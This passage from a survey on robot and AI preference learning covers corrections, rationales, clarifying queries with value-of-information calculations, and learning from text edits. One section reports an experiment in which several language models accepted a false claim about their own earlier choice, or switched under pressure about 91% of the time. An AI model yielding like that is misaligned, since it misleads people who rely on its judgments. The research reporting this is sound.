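The sum runs over every state s in the demonstrations and every number j in the state. The full training loss adds a multiple of L_mask to the usual loss for fitting demonstrations. If the language model wrongly marks a number as irrelevant, the reward model can still learn to use it from the demonstrations, but the penalty will be higher.

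In simulation, the researchers gave each of five features a positive, negative or zero weight, which allows 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. A model that used the instruction only as an extra input needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as Masked IRL. Zeroing the irrelevant numbers worked well with correct marks but poorly with the language model's marks, particularly as the number of demonstrations grew. Masked IRL still outperformed the model without masks when it used the language model's marks.

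Two experts then gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories. Compared with the model without masks, Masked IRL reduced regret by 59.4% with correct marks and by 44.8% with the language model's marks. Mistakes in the language model's marks therefore eliminated about a quarter of the improvement.

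Correct marks don't always determine which feature mattered. For "stay away from the laptop", the relevant numbers are the positions of the gripper and the laptop. If the laptop never moves, the model can compute distance from the laptop or distance from the table edge using the gripper's position alone, so the mask rules out neither feature. The simulated demonstrations covered 20 arrangements of the objects, which would have helped the model tell such features apart.

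### When the instruction is vague

People often leave out part of an instruction. Someone may say "stay away" without naming an object, or just "table" without saying whether to approach it or avoid it. Masked IRL gives a language model the phrase, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and prompts it for a clearer instruction that would explain the difference between the two paths. If the demonstration bends away from a laptop but not from a person, "stay away" probably refers to the laptop.

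Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this on six simple preferences about the table, the laptop and the person. On average, 76.4% of the clarifications included the right instruction. The next table shows how clarification affected the marks. Precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the language model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
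|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Clarifying an instruction removed many irrelevant numbers but also a few relevant ones, as would happen if the language model sometimes guessed the wrong object. Masked IRL trained on clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher success rate at picking the better trajectory than the model without masks trained on vague ones. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

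The demonstration helps only if it separates the possible meanings, and it can't do that when the laptop is at the table edge. The language model could return both instructions, which would preserve the ambiguity, or it could choose the laptop because people usually worry about spilling coffee on electronics. That choice would be based on a general expectation about people, not on anything this person did.

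A physical correction and a spoken phrase can clarify each other in the same way. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine them in a single update of the reward weights. A language model marks the features the phrase concerns. It then proposes a change μᵢ to the weight of each feature and states how confident it is. The learner starts from a bell-shaped prior around each current weight, with a variance aᵢ that is large for marked features and tiny for the others. It treats the proposed change as a noisy measurement whose variance bᵢ is small when confidence is high. Combining these with the usual model of a push gives

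change in θᵢ = (ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ/bᵢ) / (1/aᵢ + 1/bᵢ)

If the phrase gives no useful information about the size of the change, bᵢ is very large and the formula becomes aᵢΔΦᵢ, the all-at-once update with a separate learning rate for each feature.

Suppose a drag raises the distances from the laptop and the table edge by 0.3 each, and the person says "keep away from the laptop". If a and b are both 0.5 for the laptop and the language model proposes a change of 0.4, the laptop weight rises by (0.3 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.275. If a is 0.005 for the edge and the language model proposes no definite change, the edge weight rises by only 0.0015. Without the phrase, both weights would have risen by 0.15. If the person had said only "stay away!", the language model might have marked both features with moderate confidence, and the two weights would still have risen together.

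In simulated driving and robot manipulation, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone. Participants in user studies also found QuickLAP easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned. One weakness is that the language model receives the feature difference when it proposes a change, and the formula then adds that difference again, so a single accidental movement could count twice.

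### Marking objects during a demonstration

People can also point out what matters by marking it. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person attaches small printed markers to important objects before demonstrating a task, and describes what they are doing as they go. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might put one marker on the cup and another on the machine, and say "pick up the cup". The robot then learns in four steps:

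1. Record the camera images, the actions, the positions of the markers and the spoken phrases.
2. Digitally remove the markers from the images, and black out everything except the objects that the person marked or mentioned.
3. Train a network to extract features from the blacked-out images. Some of the features must match the marker positions, and together they must allow a policy to reproduce the person's actions.
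4. Freeze that network and train another to produce the same features from the full images.

Because of the last step, the robot needs no markers or instructions after training. That step could also bring back the original problem. If a bowl always stands beside the cup, a network that sees the full image can work out the cup's position from the bowl. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend adding images of other arrangements, with markers and phrases but no demonstrated actions. These images take the person less effort than demonstrations, and they can include scenes without the bowl beside the cup.

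In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table during training. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. CIVIL also did better than two alternatives on four tasks with a real arm, where the researchers had planted correlates such as a yellow cup that always stood behind the button the robot had to press.

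Marking objects takes time that a person could spend on more demonstrations. To test whether the marking was worthwhile, the researchers gave ten people five minutes to teach an arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. They managed about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech, and about 11 without. The researchers pooled the demonstrations and trained each method on a sample worth seven minutes of teaching. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests, and ordinary behavioural cloning in about 40%.

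The study is good evidence that the extra information was worth the time, but weaker evidence about spurious correlates. The other objects stood in random places during the demonstrations, so none of them predicted the right action. Many of cloning's failures came from missing the cup or knocking it over, and the markers recorded exact positions, which would have helped with both. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, and the researchers had told participants to put markers on objects of interest.

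### When people leave something out

A reason can be true but incomplete. Suppose a person drags the arm away from the laptop, straightens the cup at the same time, and mentions only the laptop. The swapping method of Peng, Sun and colleagues would create a pair that ranks a tilted cup far from the laptop above an upright cup near it. If the person cares about both features equally, that ranking may be wrong, and training on it would lower the weight on keeping the cup upright. ReCouPLe-EC would push the network to give both trajectories the same reward apart from the laptop's contribution, and Masked IRL would penalise any sensitivity to the cup's angle. All of these methods treat a feature's absence from the explanation as evidence that it didn't matter.

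People do leave out relevant features. In the pilot study on counterfactual demonstrations, none of the five participants did better than chance at listing the relevant properties of a task. Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, and suggest that the robot could remind them during teaching.

Rationales may still be useful when they are incomplete. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues also tested ReCouPLe on simulated tasks in which several features contributed to each preference but the rationale named only one. Features that contributed more were more likely to be named. The background colour predicted the preferred behaviour in training but the wrong one in the test. On a pushing task, a model trained only on choices from both tasks scored 0.367, ReCouPLe-EC 0.713 and ReCouPLe-IC 0.793. ReCouPLe-IC probably did better than ReCouPLe-EC because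 its looser constraint allows features outside the rationale to have some effect. The rationales omitted features but never named one at random or gave a false account, so the test covers only omission, the milder kind of error.

### When people invent a reason afterwards

People can also sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. In later experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces and then received the photograph they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen that face.

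Wu repeated this with the kind of comparison that companies use to train language models. Fifty people chose the better of two answers, then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as their choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, that person praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

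People's explanations after unnoticed swaps were similar in length and timing to their genuine ones, so a learner couldn't use length or timing to filter out the invented reasons. Some explanations fit the original choice better than the answer on the page, even though the person had reported nothing wrong. People therefore seem to have kept some memory of their real preference without always having access to it.

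This is strong evidence that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't measure how often their ordinary reasons are false. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and they had little at stake. They agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the choices may have been close. In a similar experiment on moral attitudes, where people have firmer views, participants missed 67% of the swaps, a smaller share than in this one. Someone protecting their own laptop from coffee probably gives more reliable reasons than someone comparing two unfamiliar answers, though no experiment described here has measured this.

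The real cause of a choice isn't always what a learner should copy, either. Position caused many of the choices in the stocking experiment, but few people would want an assistant that always picks whatever is on the right. A stated reason that doesn't explain a choice may still describe something the person values. The harmful case for a robot is a reason that does neither, such as when someone startled by the arm blames the laptop out of habit.

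Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they choose, so that they can't fit the criteria to the choice afterwards. Getting the reasons from a language model instead would bring other problems. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine nearly always objected when their earlier reasoning was still visible. When only the choice was visible, some accepted the false statement much more often, with DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Under explicit pressure to change a choice, the typical model did so about 91% of the time. All of these models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may behave differently.

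Asking people for more reasons may not help if their reasons are sometimes false. Two statements about the laptop give odds of 81 to one only if their errors are independent. Someone who has settled on the wrong explanation will probably repeat it, and the tenth repetition would add almost nothing to the first. Later behaviour is a better check. If the laptop moves to the far side of the table and the person still drags the cup away from the near edge, the edge probably mattered, whatever they said about the laptop.

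## Deciding when to ask the person, and what to ask

When a robot can't tell whether a drag was about the laptop or the table edge, it can make a clarifying query, which is a question or request meant to get evidence that separates the competing explanations. Every query takes some of the person's time, and that time is wasted if the query is badly chosen.

### Four kinds of request

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of query. In a label query, the robot carries out a motion and asks whether it was correct. In a demonstration query, the robot sets up a situation and asks the person to show it what to do. In a feature query, the robot asks about one aspect of the task in general, such as whether the angle of the cup matters. Later work often uses comparisons as well.

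Cakmak and Thomaz timed their three kinds of query with 18 people, who taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. The examples below adapt the queries to the coffee scene.

| Request | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I carry it like this?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me, starting from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
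| Feature | "Does the distance to the laptop matter?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |
| Comparison | "Which of these two paths is better?" | not measured | not measured |

Label queries take a long time to ask because the robot has to perform the whole motion. The average answer time for feature queries includes several cases where the person didn't understand and the experimenter had to repeat the question. Without those cases, the average was 4.1 seconds.

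A person can answer "no" to a label query quickly, but the robot then knows only that something about the motion was wrong, much as it does after a push. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest performing the motion in short segments and asking after each. This would show which segment contained the mistake, but several features may have changed in that segment. A feature query avoids this problem, but the robot needs a way to refer to the feature. The robot Simon tilted the bottle or moved it up and down as it asked.

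Thirteen of the 18 participants thought the feature queries were the smartest. Ten found the label queries easiest to answer, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Each kind of query always came with the same skill and scripted questions, so some of the differences may come from those questions.

People also ask mostly about features when they are the learners. In another experiment, 12 people learned four tasks from recorded demonstrations, and each asked roughly 41 questions. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries. The researchers had told the participants not to ask about the purpose of the tasks, so we can't tell from this experiment how often people would ask why something matters.

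Cakmak et al. (2010) found in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* that people preferred a robot that asked questions to one that only received instruction, and thought it was easier to teach. But Cakmak and Thomaz report from earlier work that people dislike a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignore questions they think are bad.

### Asking which feature made the difference

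A robot can combine two kinds of query by asking which of two behaviours is better and then which feature was most responsible. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, model the second answer as another noisily rational choice:

P(f | θ) = exp(β θ_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β θᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|)

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference in feature f between the two behaviours, and the sum runs over all features. People are most likely to name a feature that has a large weight and differs a lot between the two behaviours.

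Asking the person which feature mattered can separate two explanations even in a scene where no pair of paths could. Suppose one path is 0.3 further than the other from both the laptop and the table edge, so we can't tell from the person's choice which one they care about. With β at 5, someone who cares only about the laptop would name it as the reason with probability 0.82, compared with 0.18 for someone who cares only about the edge.

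Basu and colleagues tested this on driving style, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. The learner chose each query to remove as much probability as possible, on average, from the candidate weights. With simulated people, adding the feature question made learning faster, even when they sometimes answered wrongly.

Letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question helped further. For one simulated preference, the option raised the probability on weights close to the true ones after 40 queries from 0.6 to 0.8. Surprisingly, the probability fell to 0.23 when the learner also allowed for such answers when choosing its queries. The researchers suspect that their measure of a query's usefulness doesn't work well with this more realistic model of the person.

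They then had ten people answer 20 queries of each type. In new traffic situations, participants chose the driving learned from comparisons plus feature questions 74% of the time. That is a good result for the same number of queries, but each query with a feature question contained two questions, and the researchers did not compare the methods at equal teaching time.

An earlier pilot study suggested that naming a feature also makes people's comparisons more reliable. The best-fitting β for comparisons was 1.6 when people only compared and 5.65 when they also named a feature. Thinking about features may have made people more careful, but the algorithm also chose pairs that differed in fewer features, which were probably easier to judge. Peng, Sun and colleagues later extended the approach to ask for a preference on each feature separately.

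### How many bits an answer is worth

The usual way to choose between questions is by expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected gain from a question is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the part that would remain even if the learner knew the truth:

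gain = H(answer) − H(answer given the truth)

The second term is there because people make mistakes, so some of the variation in their answers is only noise.

Suppose the laptop and the edge are equally likely, and the person answers "Was it the laptop?" correctly 90% of the time. The probability of a "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The person's errors account for H(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits of that, so the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information about which feature the person meant.

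If the laptop already has probability 0.9, the probability of a "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The uncertainty about the answer is then only 0.68 bits, and subtracting the same noise leaves about 0.21 bits of information from the question.

Asking the person to compare two paths doesn't help the robot tell two explanations apart if both predict the same answer. In the example with the laptop at the edge, the person picks the path further from both with probability 0.82, whichever one they care about. The answer has 0.68 bits of uncertainty, but all of it comes from noise in the person's choice, so the information gain is zero however many times the robot asks.

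Once the laptop is on the far side of the table, a comparison can be better than a direct question. The robot could offer one path along the near edge and another along the far side. The two paths differ by 0.7 in both distances, but in opposite directions. With β at 5, people would pick the path that suits them 97% of the time, and the comparison would yield about 0.81 bits. So the best kind of question depends on the scene as well as what the robot wants to find out.

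### When the answer justifies the interruption

Information gain ignores what the robot will do with the answer. A better test is whether the answer is expected to improve the robot's behaviour by more than the question costs. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general formula for this value. For a single question followed by a single action, the robot should ask if

Σ P(y) max E[R | y] − max E[R] > c

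The sum runs over the possible answers y. Each maximum is the expected reward of the best action, with or without the answer, and c is the penalty for interrupting the person. If the same action is best after every possible answer, the left side is zero and the question isn't worth asking.

For example, three paths opened up when the laptop moved to the far side. The path along the near edge was worth 0.80 to someone worried about the laptop and 0.10 to someone worried about the edge. The far-side path was worth 0.10 to the first person and 0.80 to the second, and the middle path was worth 0.50 to both.

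At even odds, the robot's best choice without asking is the middle path. If it asks and the answer is right 90% of the time, it can take the path that suits the answer and expect 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73. Asking is therefore worth 0.23 more than taking the middle path.

When the laptop explanation already has probability 0.9, the robot's expected reward is 0.73 if it takes the near edge without asking. A "yes" wouldn't change its choice, but a "no" would bring the odds back to even, and the robot would take the middle path. Averaged over both answers, asking raises the expected reward by only 0.009, to 0.739. The information gain has fallen to about two-fifths of its previous value, but the benefit has fallen to about a twenty-fifth. If an interruption reduces the reward by 0.05, the robot should ask only while the probability of its favoured explanation is below about 0.83.

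These figures are for one trip. A robot that will carry the coffee a hundred times should count the benefit over all of them. That could justify asking even the question worth 0.009, unless later corrections would answer it anyway.

Unequal risks can make an informative question useless. Suppose the robot must pass either over the laptop or near the edge. Passing over the laptop is a loss of 10 if the person cares about the laptop, and passing near the edge is a loss of 1 if they care about the edge. At even odds, the robot should protect the laptop. If the person then says the correction was about the edge, there is still a 10% chance that it was about the laptop, so protecting the edge has an expected loss of 1 and protecting the laptop 0.9. The question yields 0.53 bits, but the robot should protect the laptop whichever answer it gets.

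*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles for interactive systems, which already called for using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking into account the burden of asking. Language models have made it possible to apply this to open-ended requests, where nobody has listed the possible answers.

REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, uses a language model to make the calculation:

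1. Propose several things the user might want, and weight each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. For each candidate question, simulate the user's answers, update the weights and estimate the reward of the best action afterwards. Subtract the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
3. Estimate the reward of acting now. If the user can correct a mistake, add the benefit expected from the correction and subtract its cost.
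4. Choose whichever has the higher value.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It also asked roughly one-fifth as many questions.

In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR used fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods tested with the same small model.

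The corrections in that test were sentences from a simulated user who knew what they wanted. A shove on a robot arm is much less clear, so a robot that acts first and relies on being corrected may only replace one ambiguity with another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

An estimate of a question's value can mislead if it measures the wrong quantity. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compares two ways for agents to use a limited number of interruptions. With nearly the same number of requests, a value-of-information rule earned 4.5 points less reward than the paper's own method. But the rule scored questions by uncertainty and did not predict reward, so this is evidence against relying on information gain alone. The test covered three GPT models and one threshold for asking.

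How much a question burdens the person also depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human. A question about one task uses attention that another may need more, so it can be better for the agent to keep searching. The agent can also work on something else while it waits for an answer, so it loses less time, but the question still interrupts the person just as much.

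### Noticing which feature the person neglected

A robot has to notice that it is uncertain about a feature before it can ask about it. Low situational confidence can prompt a robot to stop and ask, but a person's demonstrations may fit the robot's known features well and still give too little information about one of them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) call such a feature underspecified in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry coffee, concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop at a different distance each time.

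Their method, ASQ (Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying), gives every feature its own reliability parameter:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + βₙθₙΦₙ(ξ))

The laptop term disappears if a person doesn't care about the laptop (its weight θ is zero) or cares but isn't paying attention to it (its β is zero), so both cases would produce the same range of paths. High variance in the distance to the laptop therefore suggests that the person wasn't controlling that distance, but doesn't show whether they were indifferent or inattentive.

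What counts as high variance depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues calibrated it by simulating people attending to each subset of the features (16 subsets for four features). Each simulated person controlled the features in their subset with a β of 80 and ignored the rest. The researchers repeatedly drew ten demonstrations at random and recorded the variance of each feature. This gave them two distributions of variance per feature, one for when people attended to it and one for when they didn't.

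The robot then compares the variances in the real demonstrations with these distributions. For each set U of features that the person might have neglected, it computes

P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × Π P(varianceᵢ | feature i neglected or attended to)

Suppose the variance in laptop distance is eight times as likely if the person neglected the laptop, while the variance in cup angle is twenty times as likely if they were controlling the angle. If neglect and attention were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is 0.89 for the laptop and 0.05 for the cup angle, so the robot would flag only the laptop.

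A language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, such as the distance to an apple on the table. Without this step, the robot would ask about every irrelevant object, since people don't control their distance from those either. The drawback is that the robot will never ask about the apple, even when it's working with an unusual person who cares about it.

Next the robot names the flagged feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but with different values of β:

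| | Original demonstrations | Requested demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged feature | Low β | High β |
| Other features | High β | Low β |

With N demonstrations in total, the robot looks for the weights θ that minimise

L = −(1/N) [Σ log P(ξ | θ, β_original) + Σ log P(ξ | θ, β_requested)]

where the first sum covers the original demonstrations and the second the requested ones. The weighting matters because someone who concentrates on the laptop may let the cup tilt. An ordinary learner would take the tilt as evidence that the angle doesn't matter.

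Merker and colleagues tested ASQ in the simulated coffee scene, starting with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features. They then added up to five demonstrations about the features ASQ had flagged. The resulting rewards were better than those from asking about random features and nearly as good as those from always asking about the right ones, although the advantage varied when two features were missing. ASQ still matched or beat random questions when they added four irrelevant objects.

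When the simulated people neglected the cup's height above the table, the robot performed well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features also tended to be low. So a neglected feature may not need a question, and a test based on variance can't detect when that is the case. The simulated people ignored neglected features completely, as did the ones used for calibration. Real people probably neglect features only partly, which would make the two distributions harder to tell apart.

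ASQ also wouldn't detect the ambiguity when a laptop is fixed at the table edge. Someone who carefully controls the distance to the laptop also controls the distance to the edge, so both variances are low. The robot would infer that the person attended to both and would ask about neither. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats the variances as independent, although features are often correlated.

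### What people demonstrated when they were asked

Merker and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: after a general request without guidance, after watching the robot carry out the path it rated best (a rollout), and after hearing an explanation that named the feature the robot was uncertain about. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the normalised reward of the paths the robot chose.

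| Request | Weighted by feature? | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Yes | +0.021 |
| Explanation | No | −0.017 |
| Unguided | No | −0.018 |
| Rollout | No | −0.016 |

The paper mainly compares the first row with the last two, and those differences are statistically significant. But in the second row, where the robot learned from all the demonstrations in the ordinary way, the explanation made almost no difference to the reward. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were not significant, though they still slightly favoured the explanation.

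The benefit therefore came mainly from the weighting. The explanation is still useful because it gives the robot a reason to apply the weighting. If a robot asks about the laptop, it can reasonably assume the next demonstration is about it, whereas after a general request it would have to guess. The improvement was small, about 2% of the normalised scale.

The explanation did change how people moved the arm. Participants overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature it named. After a rollout, by contrast, they often misidentified what the robot had got wrong. With the explanation, they also controlled the other features less consistently. When it named the distance to the person, for example, participants varied more than three times as much in their average distance from the laptop as they did without guidance.

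The named feature varied more too, because people understood the request differently. When people were told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed. Naming a feature establishes which one the demonstration is about, but not how much of it the person wants.

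The study's setup was favourable in two ways. The explanation always named the right feature, so participants never saw the robot flag the wrong one. The researchers also told participants that all four objectives mattered and reminded them before each condition. Since nobody was supposed to be indifferent to any objective, the study couldn't show whether new demonstrations distinguish indifference from inattention. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop might avoid it because the robot mentioned it, and the robot would then learn a preference that the person doesn't have.

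Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters and requesting demonstrations only if it does. In Simon's lessons, answering a feature query took a few seconds and giving a demonstration took 24 seconds, so asking first could save time as well as prevent false preferences.

Participants didn't find any type of request significantly more demanding than the others. Five preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two the general request. Some of those who liked the rollout said it was easier to repair a path they could see than to work from a description.

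### Questions that people can answer

The calculated value of a question depends on how likely the person is to answer correctly, which depends on what the robot asks about. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, studied this for requests such as "bring me a drink" when several drinks are in view. Their system computes the information gain for six attributes, including colour, shape and text. If four drinks have different labels but are the same size, asking about the label yields two bits and asking about the size yields none. The system discards attributes that yield nothing and picks the one that yields the most.

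If several attributes tie, Terashima and colleagues' method picks the one that people find easiest to remember. To identify memorable attributes, they had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text or colour came first in five of the six object categories, and shape came first for stuffed toys. Size came last in every category.

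The researchers then compared three ways of choosing a single question, using scenes where one well-chosen attribute would identify the object.

| Method | Correct object | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model picks one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, then ease | 88.5% | 1.36 |

A short, easy question can still be the wrong one, since letting the model pick a single attribute gave easier questions but lower accuracy than letting it ask freely. The researchers did not test using information gain without ranking questions for ease, so we can't tell how much the ranking added. The test also ended after one question and left out objects the robot had failed to detect.

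A robot can also make answering easier by offering likely options. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), a robot responds to a vague request by suggesting tasks based on what the user has recently done and which kinds of task they usually delegate. The user then only has to choose. But a robot that bases its options on past behaviour could leave out the right one if it has misunderstood that behaviour.

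### Whether language models ask

Language models can phrase a clarifying question well, but they often don't ask one. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, May 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified most of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered. Even those most inclined to ask did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and supplying relevant passages made them ask less.

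This gap suggests that detecting ambiguity isn't the only obstacle. Su and Cardie think that training rewards models for answers that people rate as helpful and so discourages them from showing uncertainty, but did not test this. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so they would have asked many unnecessary questions if they had asked whenever they detected ambiguity. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

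More recent agents have a similar problem. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three agents that search the web and write long reports, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. The researchers removed details from research questions and scored the answers against the original questions. All three agents most often answered without any sign of noticing the missing details. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

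Leaving out the scope of a question or replacing its technical terms with vague ones usually lowered the scores substantially. Leaving out preferences, such as what to compare or how to present the answer, had a smaller effect that was often not significant. Citation accuracy didn't fall significantly, so a reader could easily mistake a well-sourced report on the wrong question for a good answer.

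Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers where the agent noticed nothing unclear. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the question was especially unclear, so this doesn't show that stating them is harmful. None of the three models is among the strongest now available, and two are small models trained for research.

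The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning makes models ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) found that small open models asked more when they reasoned step by step. But Madge and colleagues had told the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so their result is better evidence of how models follow that direction than of whether they would ask unprompted.

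One study compared models with people who built structures from virtual blocks under another person's direction. The builders asked about none of the 16 ambiguous references to objects or places, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends, while the largest model asked about five. People asked more often about missing details of the task, such as the colour or orientation of a block. They also often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?", which Cakmak and Thomaz would call a label query.

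A robot placing blocks can reasonably act first, because a misplaced block is easy to remove, but a robot carrying hot coffee past a laptop has more reason to ask beforehand. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that what is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another, so how often a robot should ask also depends on the person.

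## Edits and critiques of written text

A writing assistant drafts an email to a client. Before sending it, the user cuts it from 120 words to 60, deletes an exclamation mark and changes "Hi Maria" to "Dear Ms Lopez". The user may care about length, tone, or how to address this client. Each change could apply to this email only, to every email to this client, to all work emails, or to everything the assistant writes. With three changes and four ranges for each, there are already 4³ = 64 explanations.

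The learner has to infer both the intended feature and the range of cases the preference covers. It usually has no fixed list of features to choose from. Many methods ask a language model to describe the preference in words, so the possible explanations include nearly anything a sentence can express. This makes the intended feature less likely to be missing, but there are more alternatives to rule out.

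A cautious approach is to record the circumstances of an edit along with the change. The assistant in *DoubleAgents* (2025) summarises edits to an email's style and their context, for example that the user changed "Best regards" to "Thanks" when first contacting Jack about available dates. It ignores edits to content, such as the dates themselves. The note leaves open whether "Thanks" was for Jack or for everyone, but it keeps details that could settle the question when compared with later emails.

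### Describing a preference in words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out a framework for this problem called PRELUDE. It assumes that a hidden preference, which may depend on the context, drives all of the user's edits. Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged and builds up a store of inferred preferences:

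1. Turn the new context, such as the notes for an email, into a list of numbers, and find the k most similar contexts in the store.
2. Ask the language model to merge the preferences stored with them into one description.
3. Write the draft with that description in the prompt.
4. If the user edits the draft by more than a small amount, ask the language model which preference best explains the edit. Otherwise, keep the description from step 2.
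5. Store the description with the context.

After the client email, CIPHER might store "short, formal, no exclamation marks". It has no explicit step for deciding how far this preference extends and relies instead on similarity between contexts. It retrieves the nearest contexts however distant they are, so after a single edit it would apply the style of the client email to the next email, even one to the user's sister. Step 4 can also entrench a mistake, because CIPHER stores a wrong detail again if the user tolerates it.

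Gao and colleagues measured success by edit cost, the fewest tokens (words or pieces of words) one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the user's version. In the client email, the 60 deleted words would make up nearly all of the edit cost, even if the user cared most about the greeting.

GPT-4 played the user and had a different preference for each source of text, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful story for news articles. The assistant was never told the source. GPT-4 edited a draft only if it judged that the draft didn't meet the preference. The table gives the total edit cost over 200 rounds.

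| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all contexts | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

As the second row shows, ignoring scope by applying a single preference to all contexts made the summaries worse than no learning at all. CIPHER reduced the edit cost by almost a third on summaries, and a version with a different similarity measure reduced it by 73% on emails. But the preference that version inferred was closest to the correct one for the source only 36% of the time, compared with 47% for the version in the table and 25% for guessing. A lower edit cost is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has understood the edit.

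The evidence from people was limited. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority vote favored CIPHER's summary over the example-based method's in 73% of pairs. Three people also edited 20 outputs, but the researchers told them which preference to apply. CIPHER's outputs needed about twice as much editing as those written with the true preference.

### Testing each part of a preference

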